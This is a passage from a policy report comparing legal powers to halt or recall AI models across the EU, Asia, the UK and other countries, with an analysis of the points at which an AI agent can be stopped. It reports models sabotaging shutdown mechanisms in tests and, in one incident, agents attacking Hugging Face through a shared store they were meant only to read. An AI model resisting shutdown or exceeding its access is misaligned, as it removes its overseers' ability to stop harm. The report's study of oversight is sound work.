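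Internal use is the largest gap. The Act covers companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and its preamble also leaves out some purely internal uses. The three remedies in the recall clause all concern supply to others, so they can do little about a model that nobody outside the company has received. A withdrawal would not have ended OpenAI's July test, for example. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has defended the rules as covering a model's whole life cycle, which fairly describes the duty to assess risks but not the recall power.

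### The promise in the Code of Practice

Most leading developers have also promised to withdraw dangerous models on their own initiative by signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document drafted by independent experts and published by the EU on 10 July 2025. Signatories of its safety and security chapter commit to develop, release or use a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they must address the risks before going ahead, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. Because the commitment extends to development and use, it fits internal models better than Article 93 does.

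*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, which was also the weakness of the shutdown conditions in SB 1047. Breaking the Code is not in itself an infringement of the Act. But signatories rely on the Code to show that they comply with the law, so one that kept selling a model it had judged unacceptable would have little defence. The Commission must also take Code commitments into account when it sets a fine. The Code gives companies two days to tell the AI Office about a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, twice as long as the attack on Hugging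 Face lasted.

### Separate powers over AI systems

The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, the finished product that contains it. GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. Officials have other powers over systems, and some of those powers are stronger.

Articles 79 to 83 set out what national authorities can do. If an authority has good reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must check whether the system complies with the Act. If it does not comply, the authority orders the company to fix, withdraw or recall it by a set deadline of at most fifteen working days. If the company does not act, the authority must itself ban, restrict, withdraw or recall the system in its own country. Other governments and the Commission then have three months to object, and the Commission settles any dispute. Article 82 lets an authority demand action on a high-risk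 system that is dangerous even though it complies. Two narrower articles cover systems that a company has wrongly classed as not high-risk, and faults such as missing safety markings.

The Omnibus moved supervision of many of the most important products from national authorities to the AI Office. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, gives the AI Office sole responsibility for systems whose provider also developed the model, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The AI Office therefore supervises ChatGPT, while a national authority supervises hospital software that another company built on an OpenAI model. The new powers have applied since 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

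Here the legislation explicitly lets the AI Office "order" corrective measures, which under the product regulation include recalling a product or making it inoperable. The Office can also inspect a company's premises. It can impose daily penalties, which are not available for models, of up to 5% of average daily turnover on the most natural reading of the clause. The company with €20 billion in turnover would face up to about €2.7 million a day.

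It would be difficult to find a breach that justifies an order. The demanding rules for high-risk systems do not apply until 2 December 2027 or later, and they would usually not cover a general chatbot. The rules in force now mainly ban certain practices and require companies to label AI-generated content, so a chatbot that writes working exploit code may not break any of them. The AI Office could argue that danger alone is enough, because the product regulation refers to eliminating a risk as well as ending a breach. However, the Omnibus bases the AI Office's own decision procedure on non-compliance. An order against ChatGPT also would not by itself stop OpenAI from selling access to the same model through its API.

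Italy's data-protection authority has already used an older EU law to get a leading chatbot taken offline in Italy. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI, with immediate effect, to stop processing the data of people in Italy through ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked Italian users and restored access on 28 April, after meeting a first set of conditions that the authority had published. The Omnibus does not change data-protection law, so another authority could issue a similar order today. However, the order would have to be based on a privacy violation, and a dangerous model might not involve one.

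### Who may press the stop button

Article 14 of the Act requires high-risk systems to let the people who oversee them interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Those people normally work for the organisation that uses the system. Article 26 requires that organisation to suspend a risky system and inform the supplier and the authorities. Neither duty applies yet, because the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

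Perez objects that the stop-button rule leaves hard questions open, including who may stop the system, when, and who is accountable if nobody does. Article 14 gives no public authority the right to press the button. An inspector who saw a dangerous system running would have to persuade its operator to stop it or open a case.

Under the Act, recalling a system includes taking it out of service or "disabling the use" of it, so an authority that orders a recall is in effect ordering a company to shut the system off. This power is limited because the order comes at the end of a procedure and the company's staff still have to carry it out.

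The definition also covers only AI systems. Article 93 applies the word "recall" to models without defining it. If courts give it the same meaning there, recalling a hosted model means cutting off the customers who already use it, whereas withdrawing it might only stop new sales. If they do not, the Commission could instead restrict the model's availability, which would probably have much the same effect for a hosted model because the developer supplies the service anew each day.

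### Enforcement since August 2026

So far the Commission has only requested information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests sent on 29 August. One covered safety, security and outside testing, and went to companies the Commission has not named, including developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab 48 reported in October that these 30-odd companies had replied about safety, but it seems to have confused the two sets. It correctly added that a request does not establish an infringement.

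In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German news site Heise, lists restriction, withdrawal and recall as options in extreme cases. The Commission is also building secure facilities where it can test models itself.

The AI Office has few people for this work. Soares reports that it had 145 staff in July, 38 of them in its AI safety team, and that the Commission had proposed adding another 38. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigned for early use of the powers, thinks officials should focus on the few companies with the most capable models. She expected the first three to six months of enforcement to "set the tone for years". The Commission also faces pressure from the US government. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google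 under a different law in July, President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price".

By 4 December, four months in, the Commission had announced no recall, interim order or fine against a general-purpose model under the AI Act. The Act's latest enforcement step was a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December and carries fines of up to 7% of turnover. That day the Commission questioned Apple, Google and Meta about "nudification" apps, but it did so under the Digital Services Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Such an app seems more likely than a frontier model to be the first target for withdrawal under the AI Act.

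### How far this is shutdown authority

| | Recall of a model | Interim order on a model | AI Office order on a system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commission | Commission | AI Office |
| Trigger | "Necessary and appropriate" | Urgency and an apparent infringement | Mainly non-compliance |
| Measure | Provider must restrict, withdraw or recall | Can keep the model off the market | Fix, withdraw, recall or disable |
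| Binding before a court rules | Yes, normally after a hearing | Yes, if the power is valid | Yes, normally after a hearing |
| Penalty on €20 billion turnover | Up to €600 million | No specific fine | Fines, plus about €2.7 million a day |
| Review and lifting | EU courts; no set test for lifting | EU courts; no time limit or test | EU courts; must comply with the Act |

The Commission therefore has authority to shut down, within the EU, a hosted model released since August 2025 and sold in Europe. The rules establish in advance who decides, what the Commission can demand, the penalty for refusal and which court hears the appeal. This disproves the unqualified claim that no jurisdiction has clear authority to shut down a deployed model. The authority is weakest on what triggers a shutdown and the conditions for a model's return, where the Act gives little more guidance than Lutnick's letters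 did. It is also weak on speed, which depends entirely on an untested regulation.

The Commission's authority also stops at the EU's borders. Suppose the developer of the agent that locks hospital records sells it in both Europe and the United States. The Commission could probably order it off the European market within days, without going to court, which no American official could do in the United States on grounds of danger alone. But the developer could comply by blocking European customers, which would leave European hospitals open to attack by agents running elsewhere. A California order would leave the same gap.

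## What powers do China, South Korea, Vietnam, the UK and other countries hold?

Perez found a binding requirement about stopping in seven AI governance instruments. Five are from Asia (two from China, two from South Korea and one from Vietnam), and the other two are the EU's AI Act and a California law on labelling AI-generated content. In each of the three Asian countries, officials can order some kind of halt without first getting a judge's approval. Britain has no such law for AI, although its emergency legislation is broad enough to cover a dangerous model. Most other countries can do little more than block access to a foreign model within their borders.

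### What the count of seven includes

Perez counted a provision if it authorizes someone to order an interruption of an AI system or service, or requires someone to carry out an interruption or make one possible. He also counted orders to end a violation if a company might have to stop offering its system to comply. He left out measures against a single user, reporting duties, and general penalties such as the loss of a business licence.

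Seven of the forty instruments surveyed have a binding provision on stopping an AI system, but that count makes such provisions look rarer than they are. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, which all deal with much the same problem, users in distress. Eleven more are technical standards, voluntary international codes and corporate commitments, which could not give an official power over anyone. Of the remaining sixteen, nearly half have a binding provision.

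Perez counted only instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI. The count therefore also excludes cybersecurity statutes, telecommunications laws and general emergency acts, as well as two Chinese regulations, on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, that contain their own suspension powers. Perez does not claim to have covered every country.

### China's power over services

China's main rules on chatbots, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, took effect in August 2023. When a provider breaks them, regulators first apply the penalties in older laws. If those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue a warning and order corrections by a deadline. Under Article 21, they are to suspend the service if the provider refuses to make them or the circumstances are serious.

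Regulators can use this power even when a model is not dangerous. Providers that discover illegal content must stop generating it and correct the model, for example by further training. Many must also complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the government. An official could therefore suspend a chatbot more easily over a political answer or a missing filing than over its hacking ability. Perez concludes that China created these rules to control information.

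The order affects only the service. The Measures cover generative AI offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that only develop it or use it internally, so they would not cover a test like OpenAI's in July. Several leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish model weights, which a suspension would not affect. Perez notes that none of the instruments he surveyed applies to the websites where people download models.

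A second set of rules, in force since 15 July 2026, covers services that imitate a human personality, such as AI companions. Article 24 requires a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service and keep the records. Under Article 30, regulators can suspend new registrations, and they are to order the service stopped if the provider refuses to make corrections or the case is serious. The order to stop is a more serious sanction than the fine, which is at most 200,000 yuan (under $30,000) even when someone has been hurt. App stores must also remove an offending app, so officials can turn to them if the provider does not cooperate.

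Under China's Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 2026, regulators can also close a website or revoke a company's business licence for serious breaches. With the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet, officials can restrict network communications in a particular area to deal with a major security incident. They can use this second power even if nobody has broken a rule, so it suits an AI agent that is spreading through hospital networks better than Article 21 does. But it would also cut off other services in the area.

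Chinese regulators have suspended at least some small AI services. In 2024 a district office in Chongqing made an AI writing website switch off text generation for fifteen days after the site produced banned content. Taking a company as prominent as DeepSeek offline would be a much bigger political decision. If officials ordered this, the company would probably not resist, because it would need the same regulators' goodwill for its next product.

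The Cyberspace Administration can have network operators block a foreign service that breaks the 2023 Measures. This power matters less for OpenAI and Anthropic, which do not offer their models in mainland China.

### South Korea's emergency shutdown

South Korea has two relevant laws, and the older one is stronger. The 2020 version of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization provides for "emergency shutdown", in which a company stops running a technology and providing it to others. Under Article 60(3), the head of any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown if it is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply with the request unless it has good cause not to.

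On paper, this is closer to the FAA's power over aircraft than anything the EU or the United States has enacted for AI. The official can make the request without a violation, an investigation or a judge's approval. It can go to anyone who develops or uses the technology, or to companies that sell it as a service, so the power appears to cover unreleased models, which the EU's recall power does not. However, it applies only to danger to life or body. It would probably cover an agent that locked hospital records, but it would not cover one that emptied bank accounts.

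The power also has practical weaknesses. Article 60(3) sets no penalty for refusal and does not define "good cause". The science minister can recommend that companies build in a shutdown function but cannot require it, so a company could plausibly say it has no way to comply. Perez doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because every agency head holds it and no institution is responsible for preparing to use it. The legislature may have had similar doubts, since its newer AI law mentions emergency shutdown only once, in a provision that funds research into how to implement it.

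That newer law, the Framework Act on AI, took effect on 22 January 2026. Under Article 40(3), the science minister may order an AI company to stop or correct a violation, but only after an investigation. Violations include failing to manage risks throughout a model's life and, for "high-impact" systems, failing to assign people to oversee them. A company that offered a medical system without human oversight might have to withdraw it until it had appointed someone. But the minister could not use this power against a dangerous model if its developer had met all of its duties. The fine for ignoring an order is at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the ministry announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

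The AI law expressly applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users, and larger foreign providers must appoint a representative in the country. The older law's shutdown article does not mention foreign companies. When Korean officials objected to DeepSeek's chatbot in February 2025, they relied on privacy law instead. The data-protection commission persuaded the company to withdraw its app from Korean app stores while it improved its handling of personal data. People who already had the app could keep using it, and downloads resumed in April.

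### Vietnam's incident rule

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since 1 March 2026, assigns responsibility for stopping a system more completely than any other national law Perez examined. After a serious incident, Article 12 requires the developer and provider to fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Organisations that use the system must record and report the incident and help to fix it. Government agencies can also require a suspension, recall or reassessment "when necessary". Unlike officials under California's proposal, they do not have to show that the company cannot or will not contain the problem.

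Article 35 goes further, but only for systems already running when the law took effect. These have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. During that time, the authority in charge of AI can have a system suspended or terminated if it determines that the system poses a risk of serious harm, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

Oddly, under these two articles, officials could stop a 2025 chatbot because of a worrying test result, but they would have to wait for a serious incident before stopping a newer and probably more capable one. The power over older systems also expires with the grace period.

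Both articles concern AI systems, not the models inside them, so an order against one Vietnamese company's product would leave the underlying American or Chinese model available to everyone else. The law also covers foreign organisations that take part in AI activities in Vietnam, but most frontier models run on servers abroad. If a foreign developer ignored a suspension order, Vietnam would have to block its service. The government has been willing to block other companies' services. In May 2025 it told telecommunications companies to block the messaging app Telegram, which it accused of failing to cooperate against crime.

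### What British ministers could do now

Since Britain has no AI statute, ministers would rely on general laws. The strongest is Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets the government make emergency regulations that can do most things an Act of Parliament could. An emergency includes an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare, for example by disrupting health services, energy supplies or communications. The government must also be satisfied that the need is urgent, that existing law may be too slow or too weak, and that the regulations are proportionate.

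An AI agent locking hospital records across the country could meet that test, and ministers could then order a British data centre to switch it off. The monarch normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting would cause serious damage. The regulations lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. Even approved regulations lapse after thirty days, although the government can make new ones. The maximum penalty for disobeying them is three months in prison and a fine.

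These rules set who decides, how long an order lasts and how Parliament reviews it. Like California's emergency act, they do not specify what evidence would justify halting a model, and they are hard to use before harm is visible. Governments have also been reluctant to use the Act. During the Covid pandemic, ministers relied on a new statute and public-health law instead.

Britain's national-security laws are less suited to halting an AI model. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block or unwind a takeover, so it would affect a model only if somebody was buying control of the company or the technology. Section 252 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 is broader, letting a minister, with a judicial commissioner's approval, require a telecommunications operator in the UK to take steps needed for national security, including in an emergency. The definition of an operator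 may be wide enough to include a cloud company. But Parliament wrote the section with surveillance and network security in mind, and a company would probably argue that it does not cover shutting down a customer's AI model.

### The British shutdown clause

Some legislators tried to add a more specific power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates Britain's cybersecurity rules. The bill extends those rules to data centres and lets regulators designate critical suppliers, as a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026).

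Part 4 of the bill also lets ministers give directions to regulated companies. A government amendment in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) refers to directions "in particular circumstances involving a risk to national security interests". Once data centres come under the rules, a minister might try to use such a direction to disconnect a model running in one. That would probably stretch the power, because the bill is mainly about protecting the systems that essential services depend on, and a data centre's systems can be secure while a model running on them attacks somebody else.

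Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, worked with the campaign group ControlAI to propose an explicit power over models (ControlAI, *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*). His clause, *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026), would have allowed regulations letting the Secretary of State order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running in one. It had eleven other sponsors, including two Conservatives.

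The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an important network had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result could be catastrophic. Catastrophic results would have included large-scale disruption of essential services and severe, large-scale harm to human life. The minister would then have had seven days to report to Parliament. Data centres would have had to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular exercises. If officials closed the premises or turned off the systems themselves, the operator could have asked the High Court to cancel the measures or order compensation.

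Sobel's clause would also have required an incident report, and measures to prevent a recurrence, before a data centre could resume operations. But it covered only AI systems available to essential services or to a substantial number of people in the UK, so it would not have applied to most internal tests. Sobel told MPs that London is Europe's largest data-centre market, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), but the clause relied on data centres in Britain, so the minister could not have halted a model running on servers in Virginia.

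The Commons debated the clause on 16 June, four days after the American order against Fable 5. In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the House of Lords and called it a "vital safety net" (ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government rejected his amendment. It argued that Britain cannot simply turn AI off and that blocking models at home would not stop people building or misusing them elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*.

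That is a good argument against relying on a British power alone, but a weaker one against having it. A minister who can shut down a London data centre can stop an attack that comes from it, wherever the victims are. In the TechRadar column, an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot argues instead that the year's incidents came from badly isolated tests, and that cutting off an agent's passwords and network access would have helped more than a shutdown power. This may be true of prevention, but a halt order is meant for an attack that prevention has failed to stop.

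### What the British government wants instead

On 19 October the UK government proposed its own amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Further regulations would follow after consultation with industry. Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) describes very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Neither description includes a power to halt a model, but British officials who had tested one would have better evidence to present to the US government.

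The UK government has also proposed a regime for high-risk suppliers. Lord Holmes warned that ministers could force companies to submit technology contracts for security clearance before signing, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. This power would be more like the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic than a shutdown, because it would control who may buy a product.

Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* placed the UK bill at report stage in the Lords, one of its last steps. After it becomes law, ministers will still need secondary legislation to put much of it into effect.

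Sobel has since introduced a separate Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted. It would ban the "development, deployment and operation" of any AI system that could seriously damage national security because of its ability to subvert or displace human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The ban on operation would cover a model already in use, but private members' bills like this one rarely pass without government support.

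### Japan, Canada, Australia, India and Brazil

Japan's AI promotion act of 2025 contains no power to halt a system. Canada, Australia and India had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, according to Perez.

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have let a minister order a company to stop using or offering a high-impact system if there were reasonable grounds to believe that its use created "a serious risk of imminent harm". The minister could have acted before any incident and without asking a judge. The proposal failed in 2025 along with Bill C-27, the larger bill that contained it.

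A general Australian law, the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, might help officials halt a model. It lets the government direct the operator of a critical asset, a category that includes some data centres, to act during a serious cyber incident. As a last resort, Australia's signals intelligence agency can intervene in the operator's systems. Officials could use the Act to disconnect a hospital or a local server, but it would not give them control of a model overseas.

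India can block online services under section 69A of its Information Technology Act, on grounds that include national security and public order. In an emergency, officials can order the block first and review it within 48 hours. India used the section against TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps in June 2020.

Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies must also approve it. Under the Senate's text, the future regulator could suspend a system's development, supply or operation as a penalty for breaking the law, so it would need to find a violation first. Brazilian courts already have strong powers over foreign online services, as they showed in a dispute with the social network X.

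### Blocking a foreign model

Most countries host no frontier developer, so they cannot easily serve anyone with a halt order. They can still tell internet providers to block a model's website, tell app stores to remove its app, or stop local companies from paying for it. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, can ask a court to order such measures against a service that breaks the Online Safety Act. But that Act deals mainly with illegal content and protecting children, so it would not fit a model that breaks into computers.

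Indonesia blocked access to Grok, a leading chatbot made by Elon Musk's company, on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia did so the next day, because people were using it to make sexual images of others without their consent. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after the company offered more safeguards. Neither country could have switched Grok off, but the threat of losing customers apparently helped persuade the company to change it.

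Brazil's dispute with X shows that a country can force an online service to comply with its orders by blocking it. In August 2024 a Supreme Court judge blocked the site because it had refused to remove certain accounts and had no legal representative in the country. He also threatened to fine people who got around the block with a VPN, which disguises a user's location. X complied, and Brazilians regained access after about five and a half weeks.

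Blocking works best when the harm comes from local people using the service. Even then, some will use a VPN, and others will reach the same model through a different company's product. Blocking also does little against open weights, which people may already have downloaded. Like an EU recall, it would not protect local hospitals from an agent running abroad. Network operators could filter the attack traffic, but the agent might move to different addresses.

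### Asking the home state to act

A country under attack from a model abroad would therefore need help from the state where the developer or the servers are, and would first have to identify that state. Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion without knowing its source, and OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later.

The home state would also need the legal power to help. U.S. officials would face the same limits as in a domestic emergency. An export-control letter, which cuts off foreign users, would not stop an American customer's agent from attacking foreign hospitals. South Korea's shutdown article might not cover harm abroad, because it refers to "people's lives or bodies" without specifying whether that includes people in other countries.

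Even a state with the power to halt a model might refuse to use it. In June, President Trump would not exempt Britain from the order against Fable 5, and shutting down an American company's main product on request would be a much larger concession. In the Commons debate that month, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science and technology committee, warned of the opposite danger, that a foreign government's decision could disrupt British public services that depend on American technology. She cited the loss of access to Fable 5 as evidence.

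A government in this position has an argument under international law but no quick remedy. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. The government could tell the United States which company's agents were attacking its hospitals and argue that the United States now had a duty to stop them. However, states disagree about whether that duty binds them in cyberspace, and the court can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

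## Would a lawful order actually stop the system?

A halt order works well against a model that one company runs on servers it controls. It works badly against published or stolen weights, and only partly against an AI agent whose software runs on several firms' machines. Even a complete shutdown does not reverse what an agent has already done.

### When one order is enough

The June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was close to the ideal case for stopping a deployed model. Anthropic knew where its weights were, and it also cut off customers on its partners' cloud platforms.

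Another cloud partner might be less cooperative, particularly if it had its own contracts to fulfil. A federal court's injunction binds anyone who knows about it and acts together with the company it names. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would do the same. If an order were issued under a law without such a rule, officials would be safer naming the cloud company as well as the developer.

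Servers abroad are less of an obstacle if the developer is local, because its engineers can usually shut them down remotely. Courts disagree about how far to go in ordering companies to act abroad. In 2017 Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order that made Google remove certain search results worldwide, but in 2019 the EU's Court of Justice declined to require worldwide removal in a privacy case. Perez expects the same disagreement over AI.

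Officials also have to check that the company has obeyed. Anyone can test whether a public chatbot still answers, but outsiders cannot see whether staff are still running the model internally. Deletion is even harder to confirm, because a company can copy weights quickly and further training can make a copy difficult to recognise. In the Everalbum case, the FTC relied on the company's own statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had deleted its models.

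### Published and stolen weights

A developer cannot retrieve weights it has published, and someone who has stolen weights will ignore a halt order. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rate how ready various tools for a halt are. They say that preventing the use of powerful weights becomes "very challenging" once the weights reach the public or malicious actors.

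They think the technology to track chip shipments and inspect data centres is ready. Both measures could help officials find a stolen model that needs a lot of hardware, but would be much less useful for finding a smaller one running on a few machines.

A more direct method would build the control into the chips, which would stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed their authorisation. A regulator could then halt a model by not renewing. But Barnett and colleagues give such controls their lowest rating, which means that even working prototypes are lacking. They give the same rating to models that can run only on particular hardware, which would make stolen weights less useful. They describe the ratings, which date from July 2025, as preliminary. Even if the technology has improved since then, it would not help with ordinary chips that people already own.

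### Six places to halt an agent

An AI agent has two main parts. The model produces instructions, and an ordinary program carries them out, using passwords and other credentials to send emails, run code or change files. The program often belongs to a different company from the model and may run on a third company's servers. Perez identifies six places where someone could halt such an agent. The last column of the table compares these places with the laws and bills described earlier.

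| Place | Who usually controls it | What a halt there leaves | Laws and bills that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Developer | Instructions it has already issued | EU recall power; both House bills |
| Links to tools and services | Firm using the agent | Other tools and routes | Korean and Vietnamese powers; EU orders on systems |
| The program's server | Firm using the agent, or its cloud company | The program can restart elsewhere | No AI law names it; proposed British clause |
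| The model's servers | Developer | The program and its pending actions | Orders to the developer; SB 1047 would have added large computing clusters |
| The chips | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already in use | Export controls, for purchases only |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects on other machines | No AI law names it; proposed British clause |

Suppose a developer hosts a model in Virginia, and a software company runs an agent built on it from a rented server in Ireland. The agent starts locking American hospitals' records. If the developer stops the model from producing new output, the agent may still carry out instructions it has already received. The software company could cut the agent's access to one hospital system, but the agent might retry or find another way in.

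If the cloud company closes the Irish server, the program can start again elsewhere and call the same model. Shutting down the model's servers in Virginia would stop the agent from getting new instructions, but it would also cut off the developer's other customers. Withholding new chips would not affect those already in use, and cutting the power would stop only the machines in that building.

None of these steps would unlock the records. Emails the agent has sent, payments it has made and changes to database entries also remain after it stops. If the agent had stored the keys to the records on its own server, cutting the power could destroy those keys.

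During the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not modify. Perez counts this channel as another place to intervene, and closing it might have made it harder for hundreds of agents to work together.

### Which of those places the law reaches

Perez finds no AI law in force that covers a deployment's servers, chips or power supply. An order can still make a developer turn off its own servers, so this gap matters most when another company owns the servers. General emergency laws, such as section 706 of the Communications Act or Britain's Civil Contingencies Act, might fill the gap.

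The bills go only somewhat further. Orders under the AI Kill Switch Act would go to the company that operates the technology, so they might not cover a cloud company that ran only the agent's program. SB 1047's duty on large computing clusters probably wouldn't have covered that company either, and Alex Sobel's proposed clause would have covered it only in the UK.

An order may also fail if three companies each control part of an agent, because one company can keep its part running after another is ordered to stop. None of the instruments in Perez's survey provides for halting a system in several places at once. The EU's AI Act specifies who must notify whom about a dangerous high-risk system, but it doesn't set the sequence in which the companies must act or require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

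The Act can move the duty to act away from the company best able to carry it out. A firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, takes over the original provider's legal duties for that system, even though the original provider may still run the underlying model. The original provider must give the new one information and technical access, but the Act focuses this help on showing that the product meets the rules and does not specifically cover stopping it.

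Companies can cooperate without a legal duty. Antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage domain names worked together to contain Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in November 2008. But a participant later said that the group could not force its members to do anything, because they would leave. It might be harder to keep a developer and a cloud company cooperating with a large contract at stake.

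### Agents that resist a stop, or obey the wrong person

An agent may also interfere with the shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, and Perez reports that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Some did so even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Most models were more likely to resist when that instruction was moved to the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model.

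These tests were artificial, and in another study that used realistic, harmless situations, resistance to shutdown was much less frequent, at about 16%. The results are a good reason not to rely on asking a model to stop, but they do not mean an agent can defeat every order. A model can act only through its program, so someone who controls the program's credentials or network connection can stop it regardless of what the model produces. An order therefore works only if it reaches that person and the agent has not obtained other credentials.

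A system that obeys shutdown orders too readily can also be dangerous. In one case, a stranger changed his display name to that of an AI agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. It did so, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. A company that builds an emergency channel for government orders would have to make sure criminals could not use it to disable a hospital's software.

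Attackers have already targeted industrial shutdown systems. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the safety controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

### A study of 1,213 AI incidents

Perez tried to measure how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. He used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms, which in May 2026 contained 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. He set aside 80 to develop his method and excluded another 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

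In 972 of the cases, about 80%, nothing interrupted the system while it was causing harm. The test is strict because withdrawing a system after the harm is complete does not count as a stop. For example, a shopping mall withdrew its security robots within days of one hitting a small child in 2016, but the robot had continued its patrol, so Perez recorded no stop.

The system was stopped in the other 241 incidents. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76, government agencies ordered a halt in 58, and courts ordered one in 41. Platforms or cloud providers cut off the system in 34, and a built-in technical cutoff worked in only 32. Organisations therefore stopped most of the systems, which supports Perez's objection to treating the problem as a matter of designing a better switch.

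He then asked what could have stopped the other 972. In 340, someone had a means of stopping the system and did not use it. The remaining 632 could have been stopped in principle, but 506 lacked the legal authority and 126 lacked the technology. His example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that American courts used for years to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. People documented and litigated its flaws, but no institution had the job of suspending it.

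Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified every incident independently. Their classifications matched in 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop had been possible. Perez settled the disagreements himself or by rules he had fixed in advance. He also checked 24 difficult cases in which the classifications matched, and changed the answer in five. He has no agreement rate for the choice between missing law and missing technology, on which the 506 figure depends.

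That figure also depends heavily on deepfakes. Perez instructed the models to classify harm from AI-generated content on online platforms as a legal gap, reasoning that victims mainly lacked a right to have the material removed. But he also noted in the instructions that platforms cannot reliably screen it out in advance, so a reader could reasonably call many of these gaps technical.

Perez tested part of this problem by reclassifying 78 cases that one of his rules had settled, which lowered the legal share from 80% to 68%. A harsher test would count as technical all 249 of the 506 legal gaps where the deepfake rule appears in both models' explanations. That would leave 257 legal gaps and 375 technical ones, reversing the result. This probably goes too far, since deepfake victims often did lack a legal remedy, but it shows that the finding depends partly on the rule.

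For agents, the balance reverses without any reclassification. Perez counted 120 incidents involving systems that acted over several steps with little supervision, including self-driving cars and robots. Something stopped the system in 38 of them. In 35 others, a stop was possible but something it needed was missing, legal authority in 5 and technology in 30. In the remaining 47, someone could have stopped the system but did not.

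The 30 technical gaps are weak evidence about frontier models, because 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and only 6 involved software agents. In a typical vehicle case, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry in 2016 because it failed to distinguish the lorry from a bright sky. The missing technology was a system that could recognise the lorry in time. An official with complete power over Tesla could have taken its cars off the road afterwards, but could not have stopped that crash as it happened.

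The sample contains only reported incidents, so it may omit developers that quietly stopped a dangerous model before anyone was hurt. Most of the incidents are recent, and many involve deepfakes, misinformation or older prediction software. The sample also predates the July attack on Hugging Face, so we cannot use it to estimate how often frontier developers fail to stop their own agents.

### Whom could an order have named in July 2026?

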